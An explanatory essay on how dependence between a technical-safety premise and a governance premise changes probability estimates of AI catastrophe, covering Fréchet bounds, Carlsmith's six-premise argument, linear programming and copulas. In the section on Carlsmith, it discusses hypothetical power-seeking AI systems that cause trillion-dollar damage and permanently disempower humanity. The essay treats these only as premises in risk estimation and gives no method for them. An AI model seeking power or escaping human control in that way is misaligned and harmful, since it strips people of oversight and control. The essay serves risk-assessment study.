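# Modelling Dependence Between Technical and Governance Premises in AI Catastrophe Estimates

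## Why two separate probabilities do not settle how often both failures occur

An AI catastrophe estimate is a probability that advanced artificial intelligence will do irreversible harm to humanity as a whole, for instance by taking control of the world from humans. Such estimates often combine the probabilities of several premises into one figure. Many include a technical premise and a governance premise. The technical premise (T) is that developers do not make AI systems reliably safe before those systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The governance premise (G) is that companies, states and other institutions fail to prevent dangerous deployment.

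An assessor might give T a probability of 0.5 and G a probability of 0.6, and think that a catastrophe requires both. If T and G are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds would not change the probability of the other, the probability of both is 0.30. There are reasons to doubt that they are independent. A race between developers could leave too little time for safety research and also make governments reluctant to hold anyone back. The two failures would then tend to occur together, and the probability of both might be 0.40. Alternatively, a visible technical failure could frighten governments into acting, and the probability of both might be 0.20. All three values are consistent with probabilities of 0.5 for T and 0.6 for G.

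### The four-cell table

A marginal probability is the probability of one premise with nothing assumed about the other. The 0.5 and 0.6 are marginals. A conditional probability, written P(G given T), is the probability of one premise assuming another is true. A joint probability is the probability that all the named premises are true. Premises are dependent if their joint probability differs from the product of their marginals. The dependence is positive if the joint probability is higher than the product and negative if it is lower.

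Two yes-or-no premises can combine in four ways, so a table with four cells describes everything the assessor believes about them. If the premises are independent, the table looks like this:

| Independent | G true | G false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| T false | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Now suppose the assessor thinks that institutions would fail with probability 0.8 in a world where the technical problem is unsolved. The totals stay put and the inside changes:

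| P(G given T) = 0.8 | G true | G false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| T false | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

One extra number was enough to fill in the second table. Write q for P(G given T). The top left cell is 0.5 × q. The top row must add up to 0.5, so the cell beside it is 0.5 − 0.5q. The left column must add up to 0.6, so the cell below is 0.6 − 0.5q, and the last cell is the remainder, 0.5q − 0.1. No cell can be negative, so the marginals rule out any q below 0.2. Statisticians call the resulting limits on the joint probability Fréchet bounds. The marginals don't determine q within those limits, so the assessor has to get it from another source.

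The table can also be used to check an assessor's estimates. If T has probability 0.5, someone who assigns 0.6 to G overall and 0.8 to G given T has committed to 0.4 for G when T is false, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If they find 0.4 implausible, they have to revise at least one of the other numbers. These probabilities do not identify causes. P(G given T) could exceed P(G) because technical failure weakens institutions, because weak institutions deprive technical work of resources, or because a third factor damages both.

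With more premises, the marginal probabilities leave much more of the joint distribution undetermined. Three premises have eight possible combinations of true and false, and their three marginals leave four numbers undetermined. Six premises have 64 combinations, and their marginals leave 57 numbers undetermined.

### Both needed, or either enough

Positive dependence between T and G raises the probability of a catastrophe that needs both, because that probability is the top left cell. If either failure is enough by itself, positive dependence lowers the probability of catastrophe, which is P(T) + P(G) minus the joint probability, or 1.1 minus the top left cell.

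| P(G given T) | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 (independent) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

In every row, T is true with probability 0.5 and G with probability 0.6. Positive dependence makes it more likely that both failures occur and also more likely that neither does. If catastrophe requires both failures, its estimated probability rises from 0.30 under independence to 0.40. If either failure is enough, the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The change of 0.10 is a third of the first estimate but only an eighth of the second, so a mistake about dependence causes a proportionally larger error when both failures are needed.

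Whether catastrophe requires both failures or only one depends on what the author counts as a catastrophe. If the worry is an uncontrollable system that somebody releases, both failures have to happen. If the author also counts an obedient system that someone uses to seize power, a governance failure can be enough on its own. When catastrophe requires both failures, preventing either one is enough to avoid it.

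### Carlsmith's six premises

The usual reference point for a many-premise estimate is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It sets out an argument that AI systems will disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for those plans. Others have built on his division of the argument into premises. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's premises one by one.

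| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | technology |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | technology and markets |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | technology, partly institutions |
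| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | institutions, partly technology |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | institutions, partly technology |
| Catastrophe: that outcome destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | values |

The product is the "~5%" that made the report well known. Carlsmith later raised his figure to above 10 per cent in a March 2022 talk, recorded in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He said that he had become more worried mainly about the four premises from incentives to disempowerment, but he gave no new number for any of them.

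Carlsmith's arithmetic, as he wrote it, does not assume that his premises are independent, although estimates like his are often criticized for multiplying premises that obviously are not. Each of his numbers is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and the probability that a whole chain holds is always the first probability, times the second given the first, times the third given the first two, and so on. This calculation needs only six numbers because it follows the one combination in which everything goes wrong and ignores the other 63. The conditioning is easy to lose when others restate the argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad adopts the argument as a leading formulation but treats the premises as unconditional claims, and he notes the change. This is harmless for his purpose, which is to ask whether the premises are true. Anyone who then assigned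 a probability to each unconditional premise and multiplied them would be assuming independence.

The multiplication is valid if the assessor really conditioned each estimate on the earlier premises. Carlsmith notes that it may be hard to imagine fully updating on those premises, and that they "may get treated as less correlated than they are". In the running example, an assessor asked how likely G is given T might answer 0.6 out of habit and end up at 0.30, when a considered answer would have led to 0.40. Such errors compound over a long chain. Suppose an assessor who had properly pictured a world of hard alignment and tempting, unsafe products would put high-impact failures at 80 per cent instead of 65, and disempowerment at 60 per cent instead of 40. (The higher figures are invented.) With the other estimates unchanged, the total would rise from 5.1 to 9.5 per cent.

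Carlsmith seems to have conditioned his estimates, at least in places. He writes that the chance of high-impact failures rises a good deal once one grants strong incentives and difficult alignment. His appendix offers better evidence, because it restates the argument with three premises and drops the one about incentives. He then gives alignment difficulty 35 per cent instead of 40, since without strong incentives fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to deploy. Taken at face value, these figures imply a probability for alignment difficulty without strong incentives. If incentives are strong with probability 0.8, then 0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15, so that probability is 15 per cent. This is quite strong dependence, though with figures this rough the 15 could easily be 10 or 20.

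No such calculation is possible for the link between technical and institutional failure. In the report, the closest premise to T is alignment difficulty, and the closest to G are the two that follow it, high-impact failures and disempowerment. Multiplying those two probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, which stands in for P(G given T). Carlsmith never states how likely institutions would be to fail if alignment turned out easy, or how likely they are to fail overall, so a reader has the joint probability but cannot tell how much dependence went into it.

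Carlsmith's reasons suggest some dependence between the technical and governance premises. He cites careless competition and uneven caution among developers as grounds for expecting alignment to be difficult, because they make people willing to deploy doubtful systems. He cites them again when discussing high-impact failures, along with his pessimism about international coordination. He also points out that a safe method may cost money or reduce performance, so without strong coordination the cautious developers who adopt it fall behind. On his account, whether the technical problem gets solved in any way that matters depends partly on governance. He also expects that an adequate response to a failure already under way must deal with its causes: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy, and the number of actors able to take the risk. All of this points to positive dependence.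 On the other side, he expects a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people before the large ones, and if hard alignment produces more of them, it could lead to better institutions. He doubts that warnings would be enough. Positive dependence seems right to me, but these reasons don't show how strong it is.

Carlsmith's chain of premises is also only one of several routes to catastrophe. He treats its product as a lower bound because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if some premise were false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people. Any one route is enough for a catastrophe, so positive dependence between the routes makes the total probability smaller than the sum of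 their separate probabilities. Some of his reviewers object to the conjunctive form itself and would rather treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right.

### Dependent events and dependent guesses

So far the dependence has been between events, with T and G coming true together more or less often than they would if they were independent. An assessor's probabilities for T and G can also be dependent, which is easy to confuse with dependence between the events. Suppose the assessor is unsure what probability to give T and thinks a better-informed person would say either 0.3 or 0.7, with even odds. For G the candidates are 0.4 and 0.8, also with even odds. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6. This uncertainty about what probability to assign is called second-order uncertainty. Suppose also that T and G are independent events whichever candidates are right.

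If the high candidate values go together and the low ones go together, because both probabilities depend on the same view of the world, the joint probability is either 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 or 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the average is 0.34. If high goes with low, the joint probability is 0.28 or 0.24, and the average is 0.26. If the two guesses are unrelated, the average is 0.30. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. In the first case the covariance is 0.04.

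Related guesses about the two probabilities shift the central estimate even when the events are independent under every candidate. Given the assessor's current uncertainty, P(G given T) is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, not 0.6. Related guesses change the spread much more. The joint probability ranges from 0.12 to 0.56 if the guesses rise together, and from 0.24 to 0.28 if one rises as the other falls. Dependence between the events themselves need not produce any spread. An assessor who is certain that P(T) is 0.5, P(G) is 0.6 and P(G given T) is 0.8 has strongly dependent events and a joint probability of exactly 0.40.

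One person's probabilities for different premises are unlikely to vary independently, a problem Carlsmith ran into in the 2022 edition of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* According to a footnote, low-end and high-end inputs moved his total between about 0.1 and 40 per cent, equivalent to setting all six premises at roughly 32 or 86 per cent. Drawing each premise's probability at random from a range gave a narrower spread, as one would expect, because separate draws rarely come out all high or all low. He warns that this procedure misses certain kinds of correlation. He also reports that his central estimate moves between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations are salient to him, and a gloomy mood probably raises his probabilities for several premises at once.

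## What the separate probabilities alone imply: Fréchet bounds

The marginals P(T) and P(G) leave one number in the four-cell table free, but they limit its range. If P(T) is 0.5 and P(G) is 0.6, the probability that both are true can't exceed 0.5, because P(T) is only 0.5. It also can't be below 0.1, because the two probabilities add up to 1.1 and the probability that at least one is true can't exceed 1. Independence would give 0.30, the midpoint of the range from 0.10 to 0.50.

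### The bounds and their proof

Write a for P(T) and b for P(G). The limits for any two premises are:

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| At least one true | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) | 0.60 to 1.00 |

The proof uses the identity from the four-cell table, P(either) = a + b − P(both). P(either) is at most 1, so P(both) is at least a + b − 1. P(both) also cannot be negative, so its lower limit is max(0, a + b − 1). P(both) equals a × P(G given T), and a conditional probability is at most 1, so P(both) is at most a. Swapping the premises shows that it is also at most b, so its upper limit is min(a, b). By the same identity, P(either) is lowest when P(both) is highest, which gives a + b − min(a, b) = max(a, b), and highest when P(both) is lowest, which gives min(1, a + b).

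Nobody can tighten these limits without more information, because a legitimate table exists at each end:

| Cell | Joint probability at its lowest | Joint probability at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| T and G | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| T only | 0.40 | 0 |
| G only | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.40 |

In both columns, the cells for T add up to 0.5 and those for G to 0.6, and mixing the columns in different proportions produces every joint probability in between. In the left column, at least one of the two failures always happens. In the right column, institutions fail in every world where the technical problem is unsolved. An assessor may find either case absurd, but needs a reason beyond the 0.5 and the 0.6 to reject it.

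The logician George Boole gave the limits for "either" in 1854, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet showed that they are the best possible, according to *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026). *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, dates Fréchet's proof to 1935 and notes that Boole already had the limits for "both". In 1965 Theodore Hailperin showed how to calculate the limits when the assessor knows more than the marginals.

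### How wide the range is

Suppose a is the smaller of the two marginals. If a + b is at most 1, the range for "both" starts at 0 and ends at a, so its width is a. If a + b is more than 1, the width is a − (a + b − 1), which is 1 − b. In each case the answer is the smallest of the four numbers a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b:

width = min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b)

In the running example, the width is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. The range for "either" has the same width, because P(both) and P(either) always add up to a + b. Both ranges are narrow whenever at least one premise has a probability near 0 or 1. If G is almost certain, for example, the joint probability must be close to P(T), however the two premises depend on each other.

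| P(T) | P(G) | Both, if independent | Both, any dependence | Width | Highest value ÷ independent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

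In absolute terms, the range is widest when both marginals are near one half. The ratio in the last column is the highest possible joint probability, min(a, b), divided by the value under independence, ab. This equals 1 divided by the larger marginal, so it is greatest when both premises are improbable. When both marginals are 0.01, independence gives a joint probability of one in ten thousand, while the upper bound is one in a hundred.

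Dependence matters most, proportionally, for people with low estimates. A sceptic who gives each premise 10 per cent and multiplies them to get a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe could be too low by a factor of ten, even if both premise probabilities are correct. For a pessimist who gives each premise 90 per cent and reports 81 per cent, the error is at most nine percentage points, or a ninth of the estimate.

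The probability that at least one premise is true is much less sensitive to dependence in relative terms. Its upper limit, the smaller of a + b and 1, is never more than twice its lower limit, max(a, b). If both marginals are 0.1, the probability lies between 0.10 and 0.20, and independence gives 0.19.

### More than two premises

For n premises with marginals a₁ to aₙ, the limits become:

- all true: from max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) to min(a₁, …, aₙ)
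- at least one true: from max(a₁, …, aₙ) to min(1, a₁ + … + aₙ)

The lower limit on the probability that all the premises are true can be written as 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each is false, or zero if that sum is 1 or more. With many premises, the limit is above zero only if the premises are very probable. Six premises at 0.9 each give a range of 0.40 to 0.90, with 0.53 under independence. Six premises at 0.8 each give a range of 0 to 0.80, with 0.26 under independence.

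If someone wrongly read Carlsmith's six numbers as marginals, the probability of the whole chain could be anything from 0 to 0.40. The lower limit is 0 because the numbers add up to 3.85, and they would have to add up to more than 5 to raise it. The upper limit is 0.40 because that is the smallest of the six. Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent would be one of many possible values.

With three or more premises, the assessor also can't choose the dependence for each pair separately. If three premises each have probability 0.5, any two could be mutually exclusive, but not all three pairs at once. The premises' probabilities sum to 1.5, so the joint probabilities of the three pairs must sum to at least 0.5. Positive dependence isn't limited in this way. Rüschendorf, Vanduffel and Bernard state in *Model Risk Management*, a book on financial risk, that one joint distribution reaches the upper bound everywhere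 for any number of variables, but a single distribution that reaches the lower bound everywhere is guaranteed only for two.

Independence is not transitive either. If T is independent of G, and G is independent of some third premise, T and the third premise can still be completely dependent on each other. Ferson and colleagues report having seen the assumption that independence is transitive in real risk assessments.

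### Which estimates the bounds apply to

The bounds apply only to marginal probabilities. If the 0.6 in the running example is P(G given T), the joint probability is exactly 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, because the 0.6 already includes whatever dependence the assessor believes in. The same goes for Carlsmith's product, since his numbers are conditional.

An assessor who gives only P(T) = 0.5 and P(G given T) = 0.6 leaves open how often institutions fail when the technical problem is solved. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(G) could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. If catastrophe requires both failures, its probability is exactly 0.30, but if either failure is enough, it could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00.

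The bounds are the right tool when the marginals come from separate sources. One survey might cover whether machine-learning researchers expect developers to solve the technical problem in time, and another whether policy specialists expect governments to stop a dangerous deployment. Neither covers how the two outcomes are related, so a reader who combines the figures has only the marginals. This is also the usual situation in finance. Rüschendorf and colleagues assume known marginals and unknown dependence through much of their book, on the grounds that the distribution of a single risk is much easier to model and test than the joint distribution of many.

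The bounds require unconditional probabilities, and whether survey answers qualify depends on what respondents were picturing. A policy specialist asked whether governments would stop a dangerous AI system may well imagine a world where such a system exists, and therefore where T is true. The answer is then closer to P(G given T) than to P(G), and multiplying it by P(T) gives a better estimate of the joint probability than the full range does. No formula for combining the two figures will help unless they refer to the same period and the same idea of failure.

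### Narrowing the range

Most assessors know more than the marginals, and some of what they know is easy to state. The simplest addition is the sign of the dependence. If the assessor is confident that the two failures do not make each other less likely, the joint probability is at least ab. Ferson and colleagues credit this suggestion to Williamson, who had proposed it in 1989 for cases where an analyst can't say how strong the dependence is but can rule out one direction. Each row below adds the stated belief to the two marginals of the running example:

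| What the assessor adds | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| The dependence is not negative | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| It is not negative, and P(G given T false) is at least 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| P(G given T) is between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Independence | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Ruling out negative dependence halves the range by itself. The third row uses the probability that institutions would fail if the technical problem were solved, which people seldom ask about. If it is at least 0.3, the probability of G without T is at least 0.15, so the probability of both is at most 0.45. Ruling out negative dependence narrows the range much less when the premises are improbable. If both marginals are 0.1, it only raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.01.

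An assessor who prefers to state a correlation can use the bounds to check it. Ferson and colleagues score each premise as 1 if true and 0 if false, and give the joint probability as ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)), where r is the ordinary correlation coefficient. In the running example that is about 0.30 + 0.245r, so r must lie between −0.82 and 0.82 to stay within the bounds. With marginals of 0.1 and 0.9, r can't be higher than 0.11, so a "moderate" correlation of 0.5 is impossible. Ferson and colleagues give an example with marginals of 0.29 and 0.22, where setting r to −1 produces a joint probability of −0.124.

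An assessor may give only ranges for the marginals, such as 0.4 to 0.6 for P(T) and 0.5 to 0.7 for P(G). The limits on P(T and G) never fall when a marginal rises, so the lower limit uses the two low values and the upper limit uses the two high ones. With no assumption about dependence, P(T and G) lies between 0 and 0.60. Ruling out negative dependence raises the lower limit to 0.20, and assuming independence also reduces the upper limit to 0.42.

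These intervals differ from second-order uncertainty, because the assessor makes no claim about which values inside them are more likely. Some analysts add such a claim without justification. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes asking a mailing list of risk analysts to multiply two quantities for which they knew only the minimum and maximum. About two thirds of the 55 respondents gave an interval. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic approach, and most of their solutions simulated both quantities with uniform distributions. With the usual default of independence, that method makes central values look more likely than extreme ones, though nothing in the problem supports that conclusion.

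Under independence, P(either) equals a + b − ab, which can also be written as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Substituting the intervals above into the first formula term by term gives 0.48 to 1.10. This range is too wide and includes impossible values above 1, because a and b each appear twice and their uncertainty is counted twice. The second formula gives the correct range, 0.70 to 0.88.

### Partial information as a linear programme

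Hailperin's method handles any mixture of such statements. The unknowns are the probabilities of the cells, four for two premises and 2ⁿ for n. They cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each thing the assessor knows becomes an equation or inequality in these probabilities. For example, "P(G given T) is at most 0.8" becomes "the T-and-G cell is at most 0.8 times the sum of the two cells in which T is true". A computer then finds the lowest and highest values of the target that satisfy every constraint. This is a linear programme, which means minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

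Suppose the running example has a third premise, that somebody builds sufficiently powerful systems at all, with probability 0.8. The three marginals alone allow the probability that all three hold to be anything from 0 to 0.50. If we also judge that P(G given T) is 0.8, then P(T and G) is 0.40, and the probability that all three hold must be between 0.40 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.20 and 0.40. This one judgement reduces the width of the range from 0.50 to 0.20 and raises its lower bound above zero.

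Software for computing these bounds is freely available. *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, the documentation for a package in the statistical language R, shows how to enter statements of this kind and get back a minimum and a maximum. It also shows that knowing a hypothesis's probability given each of two pieces of evidence may not limit its probability given both. If the separate probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the probability given both can be anything from 0 to 1.

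Adding the marginals does not rescue the inference. Suppose P(catastrophe given T) is 0.7 and P(catastrophe given G) is 0.8, with P(T) = 0.5 and P(G) = 0.6 as before. The following table satisfies all four statements, and in it catastrophe never happens when both premises hold:

| Cell | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| T and G | 0 | 0.10 |
| T only | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| G only | 0.48 | 0.02 |

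Nobody would believe this, but rejecting it requires a further opinion, such as that two failures are at least as dangerous as one. An assessor can add that opinion as another constraint.

The number of premises limits these calculations more in theory than in practice. Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the exact range for "at least one of n events" is NP-hard, even when the inputs are only the probabilities of single events and of some pairs. This means that no known method avoids explosive growth in computation as n increases. But six premises have only 64 cells, which any laptop can handle. For very large models, Ferson and colleagues point out that bounds that are valid but not the tightest possible take only about four calculations per input.

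### Whether independence should be the default

Analysts who know nothing about dependence usually assume independence and multiply the probabilities. Ferson and colleagues argue against this throughout their report, writing that a lack of evidence for dependence does not justify assuming independence: "wishing variables were independent so the analysis is easier doesn't make them so". They would have the analyst start from the Fréchet bounds and narrow them as evidence comes in, instead of starting from independence and waiting for evidence against it. They add that independence is sometimes a worse guess than either extreme. For example, parts with the same supplier and repair history may come closer to always failing together than to failing independently.

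They illustrate the argument with a tank that a pump fills with compressed air. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if a particular relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with any one of three backup parts. If all six components fail independently, the probability of rupture is 35 per million uses. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 30 and 140 per million.

Nearly all of the extra risk comes from the one place where two things must fail together. The pressure switch fails 100 times per million, and at least one backup part fails about 160 times per million. If these failures were independent, they would occur together about 0.016 times per million, but the upper bound is 100 per million, more than six thousand times as much. The top row of the earlier table shows the same effect in a less extreme form. The value of a backup depends almost entirely on its not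 failing at the same time as the part it backs up.

When Ferson and colleagues put in plausible knowledge about most of the links, including a weak correlation between the pressure switch and its backups, the range shrank to between 34.99 and 35.04 per million, so independence had been a good approximation. When they treated that one link as unknown again, the range widened to between 35 and 135 per million. Almost all of the uncertainty from unknown dependence can therefore come from a single pair, and the analyst can leave the dependence in that pair unspecified while assuming independence elsewhere.

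Ferson gives an example with two uncertain continuous quantities, whose medians are 2 and 5, and estimates how often their product exceeds 14. Simulation under independence gives 6.5 per cent. If the dependence is unknown, the answer can be anything from 0 to 25 per cent. Trying every correlation from −1 to +1 does not find the whole range, because many different patterns of dependence share the same correlation. Yes-or-no premises are simpler, since one number describes their dependence completely. In the running example, varying P(G given T) from 0.2 to 1 covers every case.

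Critics can object that the bounds are too wide to be useful. An estimate of 10 to 50 per cent will not settle many arguments, and with more premises the lower bound is often zero. Advocates of the bounds concede much of this. Ferson and colleagues quote Williamson's remark that "the bounds can rapidly become quite loose", and observe that partial knowledge of the dependence between continuous quantities, such as its sign or the size of a correlation, often narrows the range very little.

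They reply that the method is not to blame for the width. If the range is as tight as the inputs allow, narrowing it requires more evidence, and multiplying marginals provides none. They consider a range too wide to support a decision a healthy result, because it shows people where to look for more data. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya answer the related charge that such methods compound worst-case assumptions. Their bounds exclude the same impossible outcomes as an ordinary simulation, and differ only in how much probability the extreme outcomes might carry.

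The reply is right about what the marginals imply, but less convincing as advice on what to report. An assessor of T and G nearly always knows something about the link between them, and a published range of 0.10 to 0.50 omits that knowledge, as does the single figure of 0.30. Choosing a point in the range by formula, as some reactor analysts did by taking the geometric mean of two bounds, doesn't add any knowledge. The full range is most useful at the start, because it shows how much the joint probability depends on the link between T and G.

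A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. The R documentation gives the example of the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins with probability two thirds if the host has no favourite door when he has a choice. Without that assumption, the probability lies anywhere from one half to 1, so switching is never worse than staying.

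Estimates of catastrophe can work the same way. If a government would pay for a safeguard whenever the probability of both failures is above 5 per cent, a range of 10 to 50 per cent is enough to decide. If its threshold is 25 per cent, it also needs to know how dependent the failures are on each other. If each failure has a probability of 10 per cent, even the 5 per cent threshold falls inside the range, and it still does when the dependence is known to be positive. The government then needs an estimate of P(G given T).

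## Describing dependence with a copula

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. Statisticians use copulas when they can estimate each quantity separately but have to assume how the quantities vary together. For T and G, a copula turns a chosen strength of dependence into a joint probability within the Fréchet bounds.

The method relies on a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959. *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) gives the standard statement. Any joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions of its variables, called marginals, and a copula that joins them. Conversely, any marginals can be combined with any copula to make a valid joint distribution, so an analyst can choose the marginals first and the dependence afterwards.

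A copula C computes the joint probability of two yes-or-no premises from their marginals, so P(T and G) = C(a, b), where a = P(T) and b = P(G). Independence is the copula C(a, b) = ab. For two premises, both Fréchet bounds are also copulas, and every other copula lies between them.

### Hidden thresholds

The Gaussian copula is the most familiar one. It can be applied to yes-or-no premises by assuming a hidden variable behind each premise. For T, this is how well safety research goes, and for G, how well institutions cope. Each variable follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a premise is true when its variable falls below a cut-off. T has probability 0.5 and G has probability 0.6, so their cut-offs are 0 and 0.253, the points below which 50% and 60% of the curve lie. The only remaining choice is the correlation r between the hidden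 variables. The joint probability is the chance that both variables fall below their cut-offs.

| r | Both true | P(G given T) | Either true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The correlation between the hidden variables is higher than the correlation between the premises themselves. An r of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary correlation between T and G of 0.33, and an r of 0.8 to 0.58. Someone who says the correlation between T and G is "about 0.5" could mean either kind. The joint probability is 0.38 if they mean the correlation between the hidden variables and 0.42 if they mean the ordinary correlation.

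### Two premises need only one number

Copulas come in many families. The Clayton family, for example, has the formula C(a, b) = (a^−θ + b^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ), where a larger θ means stronger positive dependence. In the running example, a Gaussian copula with r = 0.61 and a Clayton copula with θ = 1.55 both give a joint probability of 0.40, and therefore the same four-cell table. An assessor can get that table without a copula by stating that P(G given T) is 0.8.

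For two premises, then, the choice of copula family adds nothing and can restrict which joint probabilities an assessor can express. The Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern family uses C(a, b) = ab + θab(1 − a)(1 − b), with θ between −1 and 1. Here that equals 0.30 + 0.06θ, so the joint probability can only range from 0.24 to 0.36, and an assessor who believes it is 0.40 can't use this family.

Conversely, a table for two yes-or-no premises doesn't identify a copula. Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, show that such a table fixes the copula at a single point, and infinitely many copulas pass through it. They use Kendall's tau, a scale of dependence from −1 to 1, to measure how much these copulas differ. Tau is the chance that both variables rank two random draws in the same order, minus the chance that they rank them in opposite orders. For two yes-or-no variables,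 the tau values of the copulas compatible with any table always span at least 1. For the table with a joint probability of 0.40, their formula gives a range from −0.52 to 0.92. The hidden variables behind T and G could therefore be negatively dependent, even though T and G are clearly positively dependent in that table.

Even knowing that the two premises are independent doesn't identify a copula. Genest and Neslehova describe a copula that is an equal mixture of the two Fréchet bounds. In the running example it gives a joint probability of (0.10 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.30, the same as independence.

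Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, argues that it causes serious inconsistencies and that much of the literature plays them down. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) mentions several statisticians who see no major practical consequences. The second group is right about the running example as it stands, because all the compatible copulas give the same joint probability. They give different joint probabilities once the analyst changes the marginals.

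### Tail dependence

An analyst might well want to change the marginals. Suppose one assessor has worked out the dependence between T and G with marginals of 0.5 and 0.6, and a more optimistic colleague wants to use it with marginals of 0.1 for both. Copulas are appealing because they let the colleague keep the dependence and replace the marginals. The table below shows the results for the Gaussian and Clayton copulas that agreed above, and for a method that holds the odds ratio fixed. That ratio is 6, because in the original four-cell table the odds of G are 4 to 1 when T is true and 2 to 3 when T is false.

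| P(T) and P(G) | Independent | Odds ratio of 6 | Gaussian, r = 0.61 | Clayton, θ = 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0064 |

All three methods match the original assessor's judgement exactly, but with marginals of 1 per cent their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. The original judgement gives no reason to prefer one method over another, so the colleague has to ask again how likely G is given T.

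The Gaussian and Clayton copulas differ in their tail dependence, the limit that P(G given T) approaches as both premises become ever less probable. Under the Clayton copula, P(G given T) settles at about 0.64. Under the Gaussian copula, it falls from 0.80 to 0.40 to 0.19 down the rows of the table and continues towards zero.

The reason lies in the hidden variables. With marginals of 1 per cent, both cut-offs are at −2.33. If the variable for T is exactly at its cut-off, the variable for G is centred on 0.61 × −2.33 = −1.42, which is 0.91 above its own cut-off. With marginals of one in a million, the cut-offs are at −4.75 and the centre for G is 1.85 above its cut-off. The spread around the centre is 0.79 in both cases, so the rarer the premises, the further the variable for G has to fall below its centre for both to be true. This happens for every r below 1, so sufficiently extreme events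 are close to independent in a Gaussian model.

Tail dependence matters more the rarer the premises are. It is irrelevant for an assessor whose marginal probabilities are near one half. It could matter a great deal to someone who thinks technical and institutional failure are both very unlikely in ordinary circumstances, but that a single disaster, such as a war between major powers, would cause both.

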